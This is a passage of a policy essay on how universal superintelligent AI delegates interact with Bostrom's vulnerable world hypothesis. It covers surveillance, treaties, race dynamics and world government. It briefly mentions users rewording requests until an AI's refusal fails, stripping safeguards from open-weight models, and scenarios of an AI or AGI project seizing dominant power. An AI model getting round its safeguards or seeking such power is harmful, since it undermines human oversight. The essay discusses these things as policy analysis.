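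Electricity grids, water systems and payment networks are harder to protect. Their equipment may run for decades, operators can't easily switch it off for updates, and many other services depend on it. Private delegates could do little to help, because no power company would let a stranger's AI rewrite a power station's software. Zuckerberg accepts that critical systems need special help, and proposes that AI companies commit engineers and other technical resources to strengthening them.

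Attacks can also damage infrastructure physically. If an attack destroyed large transformers, for example, utilities might wait more than a year for new ones. People would die in a long blackout, possibly in great numbers. But to reach Bostrom's economic threshold, attackers would have to hit many countries and keep preventing repairs while the defenders learned from each attack. Terrible attacks on infrastructure are therefore plausible, but they are less likely to cause devastation unless a great many people join in.

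Defences against drones, unlike software defences, cannot be copied for free. Each school or stadium would need its own equipment, so this case is closer to the example of the thousand buildings. The attacker also chooses the time and place. The American think tank CNAS (2019) published an extract from a separate article by Garfinkel and Dafoe, which lists drone swarms among the cases in which nobody yet knows whether AI will favour attack or defence.

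However, a drone doesn't reproduce. If 8,200 attackers each built a thousand drones and every drone killed one person, 8.2 million people would die, about 150 times fewer than the 1.23 billion in Bostrom's definition. To reach that death toll with drones, attackers would need factories, which other people would probably notice. Drones are therefore a poor candidate for a Type-1 vulnerability, though a state that could build billions of them might be able to reach it.

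Pathogens are the worst case for the defenders, mainly because a single release might be enough to start a pandemic. The attacker chooses when to begin and can test a design against existing vaccines, at least in simulation, while the defenders may not know that anything has happened until people fall ill. If a virus's cases doubled every three days, one case would become more than a billion in 90 days. The spread would slow as people became immune or avoided each other, but the defenders would still have very little time.

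Superintelligence would help least with the slowest parts of the response. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorize it until December. Most of the delay came from testing and manufacturing. Zuckerberg's proposal to speed up approval would reduce some of this delay, but immune systems would still need time to respond, and factories would still have to make billions of doses.

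Universal delegates could do more to slow the spread. If each infected person would normally infect three others, an outbreak shrinks once people cut their infectious contacts by more than two-thirds. Billions of capable delegates could help by warning people early, arranging deliveries and making it easier to work from home. But a loyal delegate serves its principal, so it might tell a healthy 20-year-old to keep seeing friends while other people stayed at home. If millions of delegates gave that advice, the outbreak would keep growing. The defenders would then have a Type-2b problem, in which many people each do a little harm, during a Type-1 attack.

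Zuckerberg's other proposal for biology, controlling dangerous materials, might do more than any of this, because it could stop an attack before release and wouldn't depend on anybody's delegate. He thinks controlling physical components will be easier than stopping knowledge from spreading, which seems right, though biological materials are much easier to get than plutonium.

### Building defences before they are needed

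If the attacker's delegate is faster at biology, people could try to put defences in place first. Nielsen describes the general problem as supplying enough safety to accompany technologies that give people more power both to improve the world and to damage it. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed that developers deliberately favour technologies that protect people, such as secure software, vaccines and indoor air cleaning. He called the idea d/acc, short for defensive or decentralized acceleration. Buterin prefers protections that don't give anyone power over the people they protect, so d/acc appeals to people who share Naam's fear of concentrated power.

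Clean air is a good example because it works against airborne viruses that nobody has invented yet. A ventilation system or a germ-killing lamp doesn't need to recognize the pathogen, so an attacker gains little from keeping its design secret. Air cleaning would also be hard to use as a weapon, whereas an AI that designs vaccines might also learn to design a virus that escapes them. But its protection is incomplete, since people also infect each other outdoors, by touch and at home.

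The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader case for resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They oppose trying to keep powerful models in a few hands, and would put most safeguards where harm would occur. For example, a model asked to write an email usually can't tell whether the sender is a fraudster, but an email filter may recognize the fraud. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, takes a similar position. Its two writers, who claim no special knowledge of AI, think that new risks usually resemble old ones and that the necessary measures are less sweeping than either alarmists or their critics believe.

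These arguments are persuasive about fraud and ordinary hacking, where societies have adapted many times. But Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual idea of superintelligence and expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, limited by how fast people and organizations change. That slow spread would give defenders time to adapt. If a company released a superintelligent delegate to billions of people at once, defenders would lose much of that time, and attackers working alone wouldn't have to wait for any organization to change.

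Developers could give defenders a head start by giving them new models first. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by roughly four to seven months on most of the tests described earlier. That is long enough to find and repair many software flaws, but too short to develop and manufacture a vaccine at the pace of 2020, and far too short to refit the ventilation in the world's buildings. A head start therefore helps most in cybersecurity, where defenders are already best placed, unless governments have begun the slower work years earlier.

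Zuckerberg would give governments unfinished versions of new models during training so they could strengthen critical systems, and would consider letting them use advanced models first for some period. But he thinks delaying American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead. His case for speed makes sense if falling behind China is the greater danger. It is weaker for biological defence, where the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its general release may matter more than who built it.

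Someone also has to pay for defences before an attack. A person who buys a secure computer gets most of the benefit, but much of the benefit of cleaning the air in a railway station goes to people who paid nothing. A delegate looking after its own principal might therefore reasonably advise letting someone else pay. Governments can solve this by taxing people and buying the equipment, as they do with flood barriers, though this will be much easier for richer governments.

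### Unequal computing power

A balance between delegates also depends on how much computing power each can use. Meta plans to auction capacity to users who want more than the free version, which Zuckerberg says will direct it to whatever people collectively find most valuable. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI manifesto runs into reality* raises the question of how giving everyone the ability to direct superintelligence will turn out in such an unequal world.

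Inequality might make people safer if defenders were richer than attackers. A typical lone attacker would have the free version, while banks, hospitals and police forces in wealthy countries could run thousands of delegates at once. But not every attacker is poor, as Aum Shinrikyo showed, and an attacker can look for the least protected target. A pathogen released where doctors rarely test for unusual infections would soon reach rich countries, however much computing power those countries had.

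An auction also allocates computing power by how much people will pay, and many people pay less for protection they share with strangers than for something they alone will use. Entertainment could therefore outbid defence against rare catastrophes, even if everyone would be better off paying for the defence. An attacker may need a lot of computing power only once, to find a workable design that can then be shared easily, while defenders have to keep watching for years. Even outspending each attacker a thousandfold might not be enough if one wealthy group published its results.

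The danger to the balance that Zuckerberg takes most seriously is an AI that improves itself. He imagines one that learned to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity. If nobody else could copy the improvement, an AI with 1 per cent of the world's computing power would have slightly more effective capacity than everyone else combined. Giving everyone a delegate wouldn't prevent this, because the imbalance would arise inside a laboratory.

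Zuckerberg's answer is for laboratories and cloud companies to build enough computing capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while people direct "the significant majority" of it. He also thinks several laboratories might reach self-improvement at about the same time, and says they should coordinate if they see signs of harmful behaviour. But he calls AI probably the most competitive industry in history, and says any laboratory that holds back on self-improvement will fall behind. A company that kept most of its computers working for its customers would rely on its rivals to do the same, and Zuckerberg proposes no way to make them do so.

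## Universal surveillance as a remedy

Once a pathogen is spreading, even billions of well-advised people can only limit the damage. Bostrom's remedy for a Type-1 vulnerability is to stop attackers while they are still preparing, which would require far closer monitoring than any state carries out now.

### From deterrence to interception

Punishment can keep ordinary crime at a tolerable level even when the police solve only some cases, but people in the apocalyptic residual may be willing to die. Bostrom thinks deterrence would not be enough to stop them "even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught".

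Deterrence would still reduce the number of attackers. Aum Shinrikyo expected its members to outlive the war it wanted, so they had something to lose, and fear of prosecution might make careless people listen to their delegates. But deterrence would not stop the most determined attackers, and one of them would be enough to cause a catastrophe with a sufficiently deadly pathogen.

The alternative is interception, in which the police notice the preparations and step in. Bostrom says its feasibility depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether an observer can tell them apart from lawful behaviour. Biological attacks are hard to tell apart from lawful work because growing a virus for a vaccine involves many of the same steps as growing one for a massacre. Delegating the work to a personal superintelligence would also make a plot quicker and leave fewer traces.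 Even so, Bostrom thinks a state that made full use of existing technology could stabilize a considerable share of possible Type-1 vulnerabilities.

### The High-tech Panopticon

In the eighteenth century the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison called the Panopticon, whose inmates would behave because an unseen guard might be watching. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon doesn't rely on that uncertainty, because it really does watch everybody all the time. It works in four steps:

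1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. It continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. People may take it off only where other sensors can do its job, which includes most buildings and vehicles.
2. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive. It works out what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.
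3. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
4. The officer decides what to do. He or she can speak to the wearer through the tag, ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Officers may arrest a wearer who keeps refusing to stop.

Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the full range of uses for such a system. To protect privacy, software would blur intimate body parts and could hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. AI and human overseers would watch the officers for abuse. The authorities would not need to break anyone's encryption, because the tags would capture what people typed and what was on their screens.

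### What 140 dollars a year would buy

Bostrom says that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the price fell to about 140 US dollars a person a year, though he doesn't estimate what the system would cost. In 2019, when he wrote, 140 dollars for each of 7.7 billion people came to about 1.08 trillion dollars. His claim was true only with GDP measured at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poor countries. On that measure the total was 0.8 per cent of world GDP (roughly 135 trillion dollars), compared with about 1.2 per cent at market exchange rates (roughly 88 trillion).

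At 140 dollars a person, universal surveillance would cost 1.15 trillion dollars for today's 8.2 billion people. That is just under 1 per cent of current world GDP at market rates (about 120 trillion dollars), or a little over half a per cent at purchasing power parity (a little over 200 trillion). Market rates are the better guide to most of the cost, because cameras, chips and data storage trade at world prices. Poor countries would struggle most to pay, since 140 dollars is 0.2 per cent of output in a country that produces 70,000 dollars a person but 20 per cent in one that produces 700 dollars.

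It is harder to say whether 140 dollars would be enough. A tag that sent modest-quality video at one megabit a second would upload nearly 4 terabytes a year. The budget would then allow less than 4 cents a gigabyte for transmission, storage, analysis, the officers and the tag itself. If everyone wore a tag, the total would be about 32 trillion gigabytes a year, probably several times what the whole internet carries now. Analysing the video on the device and uploading only the alarms would avoid most of this traffic.

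Cost probably wouldn't stop a frightened rich country from building such a system. According to *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026), the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014, about $940 a person. Bostrom expects that, at his estimated cost, the system would pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes, which would save money on police, courts and prisons. That would depend on the system working as described and on officers handling its alarms cheaply.

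### A delegate that reports on its principal

If everyone had a delegate, the equipment for this system would already exist. Bostrom mentions that glasses could replace the tag, and that the device could help its wearer as well as monitor them. Zuckerberg describes much the same product without the policing, and his own agent monitors his sleep and watches him train. Bostrom thought a society might move towards total transparency through a series of convenient steps, until "one more turn of the screw" produced the Panopticon.

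A delegate would also be a better monitor than a tag. A tag shows someone mixing liquids, but a delegate that had spent weeks helping to plan the work would have the context to identify what the liquids are for. It could raise the alarm months earlier and could often distinguish a thriller writer from a murderer.

Somebody would have to decide what a delegate reports. If it refused to help with mass murder but told nobody, its principal could look for help elsewhere. At the other extreme, it could report every angry remark. Lawyers face a milder version of this problem. In most American states they may reveal a client's confidences to prevent a death that is reasonably certain, but must usually keep quiet about past crimes. A delegate with a similar rule would report a definite plan but not a violent fantasy. That line would be hard to draw for a biological attack, which may look like legitimate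 research until late in the process.

Bostrom's argument supports having a delegate report only a short list of acts. He wants the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, and he says his reasoning justifies other kinds of control only to the extent that they help create that ability. A delegate that reported all breaches of local law would go much further, since in countries that punish homosexuality or apostasy it would inform on its principal for those.

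Who receives the report also matters. The police can act on it quickly, but some police forces serve rulers their citizens have good reason to fear. The delegate's manufacturer could check reports before passing them on, though a private company would then decide whom the state investigates. A court could check them with more legitimacy, but it would be slower. In every case the delegate would no longer be fully loyal to its principal. People would know this, and some would stop confiding in it, including troubled people it might have talked out of violence.

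### Private mode

Zuckerberg says people should have a "fully private mode" in which neither Meta nor any other provider can see their information or give anyone else access to it. In the same letter he asks AI companies to help law enforcement identify people who try to misuse their systems. He doesn't explain how a company could identify someone whose conversations it can't see.

A delegate in private mode could still refuse dangerous requests, because that needs no outside observer. But Meta would not see a user rewording the same request a hundred times until one version worked, and so would find the weakness harder to fix. The delegate could send an alarm by itself, but then the mode would no longer be fully private. The letter's legal and safety boundaries for agents might allow this, but Zuckerberg doesn't spell them out.

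Zuckerberg compares private mode with the encryption on WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. The comparison is imperfect because WhatsApp can deliver a message without reading it, but an agent has to read its user's plans to help with them. To keep those plans private, the computing would have to happen on the user's device or on servers that hide the data from their operator. Meta also has a commercial reason to learn about its users. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* notes that the letter doesn't discuss the advertising that Meta's main products carry.

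### Leaving for an unmonitored delegate

Most people would probably keep a monitored delegate if it was free and worked well, but would-be attackers would have a strong reason to switch to an unmonitored one. Suppose that 1 per cent of people, or 82 million, ran open-weight delegates that reported nothing. Nearly all of the 8,200 people in Bostrom's residual would probably be among them, so the system would miss almost all the would-be attackers even though it monitored 99 per cent of humanity.

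Users would lose little by switching to open-weight models, which lag the best closed ones by months, and they could remove a reporting function as they can other safeguards. Zuckerberg opposes restricting open models, including foreign ones, and says Meta will soon release some again.

Other people's delegates might still detect an attacker who stopped using a monitored one. A supplier's delegate might query an odd order, and a neighbour's glasses might pick up equipment being carried upstairs. That would catch clumsy attackers, but someone with a locked room and a patient adviser could avoid much of this detection. To catch the rest, a state would have to ban unmonitored delegates and enforce the ban by inspecting computers, controlling chips or making everyone wear a tag after all.

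The ban would mostly affect harmless people. The 82 million would include dissidents, companies with trade secrets, and people who dislike being watched. Even if every attacker were among them, attackers would make up only one in 10,000 of the group. Officials might still be tempted to treat the use of a private delegate as grounds for suspicion.

### A thousand suspects for each attacker

Any monitoring system will flag some innocent people, and when attackers are very rare, even a small error rate can make false accusations far outnumber true ones. Suppose the system wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the world's population, or 8.2 million people, which would be very accurate for a judgement about what someone intends to do. If one person in a million is an attacker, there would be 1,000 innocent suspects for each attacker, even if the system caught every attacker.

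Bostrom predicts that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, though he does not recommend this. Even that ratio would require the system to wrongly flag no more than 820,000 people, or 1 in 10,000. The airline pilots' record suggested that the number of people willing to kill on this scale might be a hundred times smaller, which would lower the limit by the same factor.

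| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Total | For each attacker, if there are 8,200 | For each attacker, if there are 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 million | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 8,200 | 1 | 100 |

How bad these ratios are depends on what happens to the suspects. If a freedom officer asked each of them one question a year, this would be less trouble than airport security. Imprisoning 8.2 million people would increase the world's prison population of about 11 million by about three quarters. Bostrom mentions milder responses, such as barring people under weak suspicion from buying the necessary equipment, or requiring only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" to wear tags. Tags for 8.2 million people would cost a thousandth as much as tags for everyone, but they wouldn't stop an attacker who wasn't on the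 list.

An error rate per person also understates how many false alarms a system would raise if it judged people continuously. If the AI assessed everyone once a minute for 16 waking hours, and was wrong once in 10,000 judgements, it would raise 787 million false alarms a day. If each alarm took an officer five minutes to review, about 8.2 million officers would have to work an eight-hour shift every day. Bostrom suggests that 100 randomly chosen citizens could instead watch each anonymized clip and vote, and the authorities would see it only if at least 10 of them thought it needed investigating. At 787 million clips a day, everybody on Earth would have to watch nearly ten clips daily.

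A further check on each suspect would clear many innocent people, but it would also clear some attackers. If an attacker had to fail two checks before the police acted, and each check caught 90 per cent of attackers, 19 per cent would get through, reducing eight catastrophes a year to about one and a half. Like the defences against an attack already under way, the system would have to miss no more than about one attacker in a thousand, while wrongly accusing almost nobody. Developers couldn't easily find out whether a system was that good, because there are hardly any real plots of this kind and they would have to test it on simulated ones.

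### Turnkey totalitarianism

Accurate surveillance could still be dangerous. In *The Future of Surveillance*, Garfinkel wants to avoid both surveillance without privacy or accountability and surveillance too weak to prevent an attack. Measures against either outcome can easily make the other more likely.

Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez on compulsory cameras in people's homes that the police could switch on only with a warrant. Sanchez warns that officials might obey the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and a later government could misuse them out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in its own judgement. Bostrom calls this risk "turnkey totalitarianism".

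Past tyrannies needed many human helpers. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and perhaps 190,000 informers in a country of 16 million, or roughly one person in 60, and the regime still fell in 1989. If every citizen had an AI delegate, a government could use the delegates as informers without recruiting anyone. An official who refused an order to spy on the opposition would no longer prevent the spying.

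Officials also abuse surveillance for private reasons. The US National Security Agency admitted in 2013 to a dozen cases of deliberate misuse over the previous decade, several by employees looking up romantic partners. If one in a thousand of 8.2 million freedom officers did something similar, there would be 8,200 abusers. Bostrom's overseers would catch some of them, but an automated system with fewer officers would give fewer people the opportunity.

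Universal surveillance could inhibit speech even if no one abused the system. Bostrom thinks people who believed everything was on the record might become guarded and blandly conventional, for fear of provoking an outrage mob or permanently damaging their careers. Delegates could make this worse, because people would use them to think aloud and might avoid even exploring an unpopular idea. A short list of reportable offences would help only if people trusted it to stay short.

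Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, weighs the benefits and harms of ubiquitous, real-time, worldwide surveillance and concludes that it is not a good idea "as things stand". This doesn't contradict Bostrom, who makes no overall judgement and whose case for surveillance is stronger the more likely his hypothesis is to be true. Someone could agree with Brewer today and still support surveillance later if a recipe for ruin appeared.

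### Structured transparency

Bostrom would guard against abuse by designing the system so that several independent parties must consent before it operates and each official sees only what they need. He borrows the term "structured transparency" for this. Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) similarly proposes "provably beneficial surveillance" as a possible way to keep most of the benefits of liberal institutions without exposing everyone to catastrophe.

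In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), Trask, Bluemke and colleagues define the aim as enforcing rules, fixed in advance, about who may know what, when, and what they may do with it. A bomb-sniffing dog is a simple example, because it can show whether a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is inside. Secret ballots do something similar for a whole country, since everyone learns the result without learning how their neighbours voted.

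Such systems are difficult to build for three reasons. Whoever receives information can usually copy it and use it for something else. One fact is hard to share without others, as when a driving licence that proves someone's age also shows their address. And an overseer who checks for misuse must see the data, so the overseer needs oversight too. Trask and colleagues argue that cryptography can ease all three problems, and divide the task into five parts. They don't discuss monitoring delegates, but the parts apply to it as follows.

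| Component | What it means | What it would mean for a monitoring delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Processing information without seeing it | The check runs on the principal's device, and nobody else reads the conversations |
| Output privacy | The result doesn't reveal the rest of the data | An alarm contains the suspected plan and nothing more |
| Input verification | The data come from a source the recipient can trust | The recordings are real and the delegate's software is the approved version |
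| Output verification | The computation was the agreed one | Auditors confirm that the delegate looked only for listed offences |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the rules alone | Adding an offence to the list requires several independent bodies |

This design would substantially limit snooping by officers, who would see nothing about anyone who had not set off an alarm. Auditors could also check the system without reading people's conversations.

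But Trask and colleagues offer a framework and do not test a working system for catching attackers. Their worked examples are medical research, household energy meters and credit scoring. They leave verification out of the energy example because nobody has a reason to falsify the data, whereas a would-be mass murderer would have good reason to cover a camera or feed it old video. They also report that the field still lacked the general-purpose software needed for wide use, and that one of the main techniques, computing on encrypted data, needs heavy computation even for simple tasks. Interpreting the lives of billions of people would need far more.

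Output privacy is especially ill-suited to this purpose. Its main tool, differential privacy, adds calibrated noise to results so that statistics about a group reveal almost nothing about any member. This works for counting infections, but a monitor must identify individuals, so every false alarm would still expose an innocent person. Cryptography can prove that the agreed test ran, but not that the test is accurate.

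Technical tools cannot make the people who control a surveillance system independent of one another. Requiring five signatures to extend the list of offences gives no protection if one government can arrest all five signatories. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the tools are "morally agnostic" and would serve a malevolent designer just as well. Bostrom suggests there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that is effective and "somewhat resistant" to misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to build one. He adds that even a sound system might lead others to copy it without its safeguards.

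### Years to build, hours to respond

Bostrom argues against waiting for a specific danger to appear before building the High-tech Panopticon. Building it would take many years, in addition to the time needed to win political support, while the warning might last only hours or days. He imagines a leading laboratory publishing an article and, a week later, a blogger explaining how anyone could use the result for mass destruction.

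Bostrom therefore considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He admits that this would make oppression more likely. But a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a much cruder one begun in the panic after an attack, so the overall risk of totalitarianism could fall. Even if it rose, he thinks protection against Type-1 threats might justify the added risk.

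Universal delegates would weaken the case for building a separate network of tags in advance, because a company that supplied billions of delegates could add a reporting function in an overnight update. A standby system would in effect exist as soon as everyone had a delegate, even if no parliament had voted for it, which makes turnkey totalitarianism a more immediate worry. Owners of open-weight delegates on private machines could decline the update.

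A surveillance system on standby also needs a warning before anyone switches it on. In Bostrom's example, a blogger's post provides that warning. But if an attacker's delegate designed a pathogen in private, the first sign might be patients in hospital. To catch that attacker, the monitoring would have to run all the time, despite the harm to speech and privacy, and probably before any disaster had persuaded the public to accept it. It would also have to run in every country, including those whose governments or citizens had refused it.

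## A global governor as a remedy

Perfect policing inside one country would leave its people exposed to attacks prepared in another. Bostrom's last remedy is effective global governance. Whoever provided it would be a global governor, which here means any body, state or AI able to impose rules on every state on catastrophic risk.

### One permissive state

Suppose one country of 10 million people let its residents have unrestricted delegates and every other country did not. If one person in a million wants to destroy civilization, ten such people would live there. If each made one attempt a year and one attempt in a thousand succeeded, that country alone would expose the world to a yearly risk of about 1 per cent. Its government would also have too little incentive to act, because the country has roughly 0.1 per cent of the world's population and nearly all the victims of a worldwide pandemic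 would be foreigners.

Attackers in other countries could move to the permissive country or rent computers there over the internet. If 80 of them did, the yearly risk would rise to almost 9 per cent. If anyone there published an unrestricted model for download, every other government would have to search its own citizens' computers for copies.

Bostrom considers a biological black ball that one malicious person could use to start a pandemic killing billions. He thinks it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the means of preventing this, and he calls a state that refuses to adopt them a "delinquent member of the international community". He compares such a state, even one whose institutions otherwise work admirably, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. He mentions a high regard for personal freedom and a constitutional right to privacy as reasons a state might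 refuse, so some of the delinquents could be liberal democracies. He would accept any mechanism that prevented malicious use almost perfectly, so a state that could secure every delegate or every chip might comply without watching everybody.

Voluntary compliance is unlikely to be complete. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had a 99 per cent chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that all would comply would be about 14 per cent. Richer states could pay for the safeguards in states that couldn't afford them, but money might not persuade a government that objected to them in principle.

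### Races between states

Domestic policing helps even less with Type-2a vulnerabilities, in which powerful actors have reasons to do something devastating. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were good at taxing, conscripting and spreading propaganda. A government that could monitor all its citizens might therefore stop private attackers but become more dangerous to its neighbours.

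Generals and presidents would have delegates too. During the Cold War, missile submarines helped keep the peace because neither side expected to destroy the other's fleet in a first attack. A superintelligence asked to protect a country from nuclear attack might look for a reliable way to track a rival's submarines. If it found one, the country's government could be tempted to strike first, and a rival that merely suspected the discovery might attack before it did.

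Governments could also compete over how much freedom to give delegates. A country that restricted them might lose businesses and scientists to one that didn't, so each government might allow more than it considered safe. Zuckerberg's warning that a one-month delay could let foreign models race ahead is an example of this pressure.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to ask whether two superpowers could stop racing to build superintelligence without anyone forcing them. Each can race, with a 15 per cent risk of losing control of the AI, or pause to make it safe. Winning safely is worth 1, and a loss of control gives both sides a payoff of −C.

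A simplified version shows the logic. Suppose the states are equally strong, the winner takes everything, and a state that races while the other pauses is certain to win. One state's expected payoffs are then:

| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state pauses | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| This state races | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If the rival pauses, racing is the better choice only when C is below about 2.3. So neither government gains by breaking a joint pause if both think losing control would be more than 2.3 times as bad as winning would be good. But if the rival races, racing is always better, because pausing gives up the prize and leaves the danger in place. Above the threshold, a joint pause and a race can therefore both last, and which one happens depends on whether each government trusts the other to pause. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust".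 In their fuller model, which allows for uncertainty about who would win, a high enough C makes pausing the best choice whatever the rival does. Pausing also becomes easier when the loser keeps part of the prize. If it kept 30 per cent, the threshold in the simplified version would fall to 1.3.

This suggests that two frightened superpowers might need only inspectors they both trusted, without an authority strong enough to coerce them. But the model comes from an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The 15 per cent risk is an assumption based on surveys of researchers. The model also covers only two states, and only the danger of an AI that nobody controls. A misused loyal delegate could come from any country where someone could publish one.

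### A private gain of 1 per cent

Universal delegates could also create Type-2b vulnerabilities, in which many small harms add up to devastation. Bostrom imagines an action open to almost everyone that saves each person who takes it some fraction of their annual income, but devastates civilization if half the world's people take it. He suspects that a saving of 1 per cent or less would be enough to tempt half of them. He points to how little most people give to global charities, though he concedes that people may sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to do good.

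World output is now about 14,600 dollars a person, so 1 per cent is about 146 dollars a year. Many people pass up savings of that size because they don't know about them or can't be bothered. A loyal delegate would find every such saving and could collect it without any effort from its principal. It might, for example, obtain the strongest antibiotic for every minor infection, which would help the patient slightly and encourage resistant bacteria. That wouldn't devastate civilization, but billions of superintelligent delegates would be looking for every similar small advantage.

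Greater altruism would help only a little. According to Bostrom, making people willing to forgo 2 per cent of their income instead of 1 per cent would prevent disaster only where the harmful option saved them between 1 and 2 per cent.

Delegates might also make cooperation easier. They could negotiate a contract among millions of people, each of whom promised to abstain as long as enough others did, and check that everyone kept the promise. But each person would still do best by staying out while others signed, and a loyal delegate would tell its user this.

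These problems don't require the near-perfect prevention that an easy-to-make pathogen would. If the damage accumulates slowly and people can see who is causing it, governments can fine offenders afterwards and tolerate a few cheats. A governor would mainly have to stop countries from profiting by letting their own residents cheat.

### Inspectors with a treaty

The least drastic governor would be an international body that inspected states with their consent. To prevent a safe first strike, Bostrom suggests ordering every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and making inspections as intrusive as necessary. Alternatively, the governing institution could keep an arsenal in case a state secretly rebuilt one. The equivalent for delegates would be inspectors who had access to data centres, chip factories and AI laboratories, and perhaps had a better AI than any state was allowed to have.

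The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, in an essay for the Cato Institute, uses it to argue that the world doesn't need a government to solve global problems. He thinks agreement among a few major powers is often enough. Those powers produce most of the world's greenhouse gases, for example, so smaller states can do little damage by free-riding. This is a good argument for emissions but a poor one for pathogens, because a pandemic could start in a single permissive state.

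An agreement among a few governments might influence countries outside it, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Those governments could refuse to supply chips to any country that rejected the rules. They would have much less influence over a model that was already small enough to run on ordinary computers.

Any treaty is weak because it depends on the consent of its members. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme, which the convention had no inspectors to discover. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. An AI model is much easier to hide than a uranium plant or a fermentation tank. Fear does not reliably produce agreement either. Bostrom estimates that states spent well over 10 trillion dollars on nuclear arms, and decades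 of living with the nuclear threat brought only limited disarmament.

### A dominant superpower

A strong enough state could impose rules without anyone's consent. Bostrom says that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, one superpower would be enough if it were so dominant that in a dire emergency it could force the rest of the world to accept safeguards. Such a state could act faster than a treaty body, and it wouldn't have to govern other countries in ordinary times. But it would need to detect the danger abroad and overcome any state that resisted, including one with nuclear weapons.

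*AGI and World Government* (2026), a work in progress from the research organization Forethought, describes how AI might give a state this position. It considers the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people at nearly every task. The project's governing board would by default decide whose instructions the AI followed. If the AI then improved itself rapidly into a superintelligence, the project might be able to build a robot army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. It would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned one. How likely this is depends on how fast and for how long AI improves, and on whether the project can manage without outside suppliers.

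Rivals who saw this coming might steal the AI, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack. Trying to become the governor could therefore start the war that a governor is supposed to prevent, so Forethought recommends giving outsiders large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. It would also prefer a coalition of democracies to a single state or company, because the other members could oppose one that turned authoritarian.

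Universal delegates would make dominance harder to achieve. If everyone had an equally capable delegate, a superpower's generals would receive no better advice than their opponents. The superpower would still have more soldiers, factories and computers, but it would have to exempt at least itself from equal capability to gain the kind of lead that Forethought describes.

### Singletons

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses "singleton" as the most general term for a world under one authority, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. It might be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could also permit great variety, as a liberal state does.

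Some singletons would have no central institution. Bostrom imagines one based on a moral code whose followers favor one another, so that joining eventually benefits even people who don't believe in it. Delegates could enforce such a code by refusing to trade with any delegate that couldn't prove it obeyed a ban on helping with mass murder. An attacker would then struggle to buy equipment, but could ignore the code if they already owned the equipment or found one careless supplier.

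A singleton might arise from a technological breakthrough, gradual integration or the shock of a disaster. States founded the League of Nations and the United Nations after world wars. Human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states, and Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) reports that the political scientist Alexander Wendt went further and called a world government "inevitable". But long trends are weak evidence about the next few decades, when universal delegates might arrive.

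Bostrom's argument supports a governor that can stop great-power wars, arms races in weapons of mass destruction, reckless development races and the worst commons problems. It needn't make states cooperate on anything else, so his hypothesis doesn't require a full singleton. A governor that had only those powers, and that its members could later abolish, wouldn't be a singleton, because it couldn't defeat every threat to its own existence. This limit would make it safer, but a state determined to escape its rules might be able to destroy it.

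### A superintelligence with a short list

A superintelligence might enforce a few rules and leave everything else alone. Bostrom describes a machine that people would hardly notice in daily life, a "subtle enforcer" of background conditions such as security. Its rules might forbid releasing pandemic agents, setting off nuclear weapons or building an AI able to defeat it.

New technologies give individuals more power to attack, and some scholars respond that states should monitor their citizens more closely. Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, argues that the same spread of power also weakens the states that would do the monitoring. The only plausible escape Torres sees is a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence under a new social contract, which makes it urgent to learn how to keep such an AI beneficial.

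Torres's premise is weaker if police and armies have far more computing power than citizens, as Zuckerberg expects. It is strongest for poor or disorderly states, where attackers would also find it easiest to operate. A governor that relied on every state's police would be only as effective as the weakest force, whereas a superintelligence could do the policing itself.

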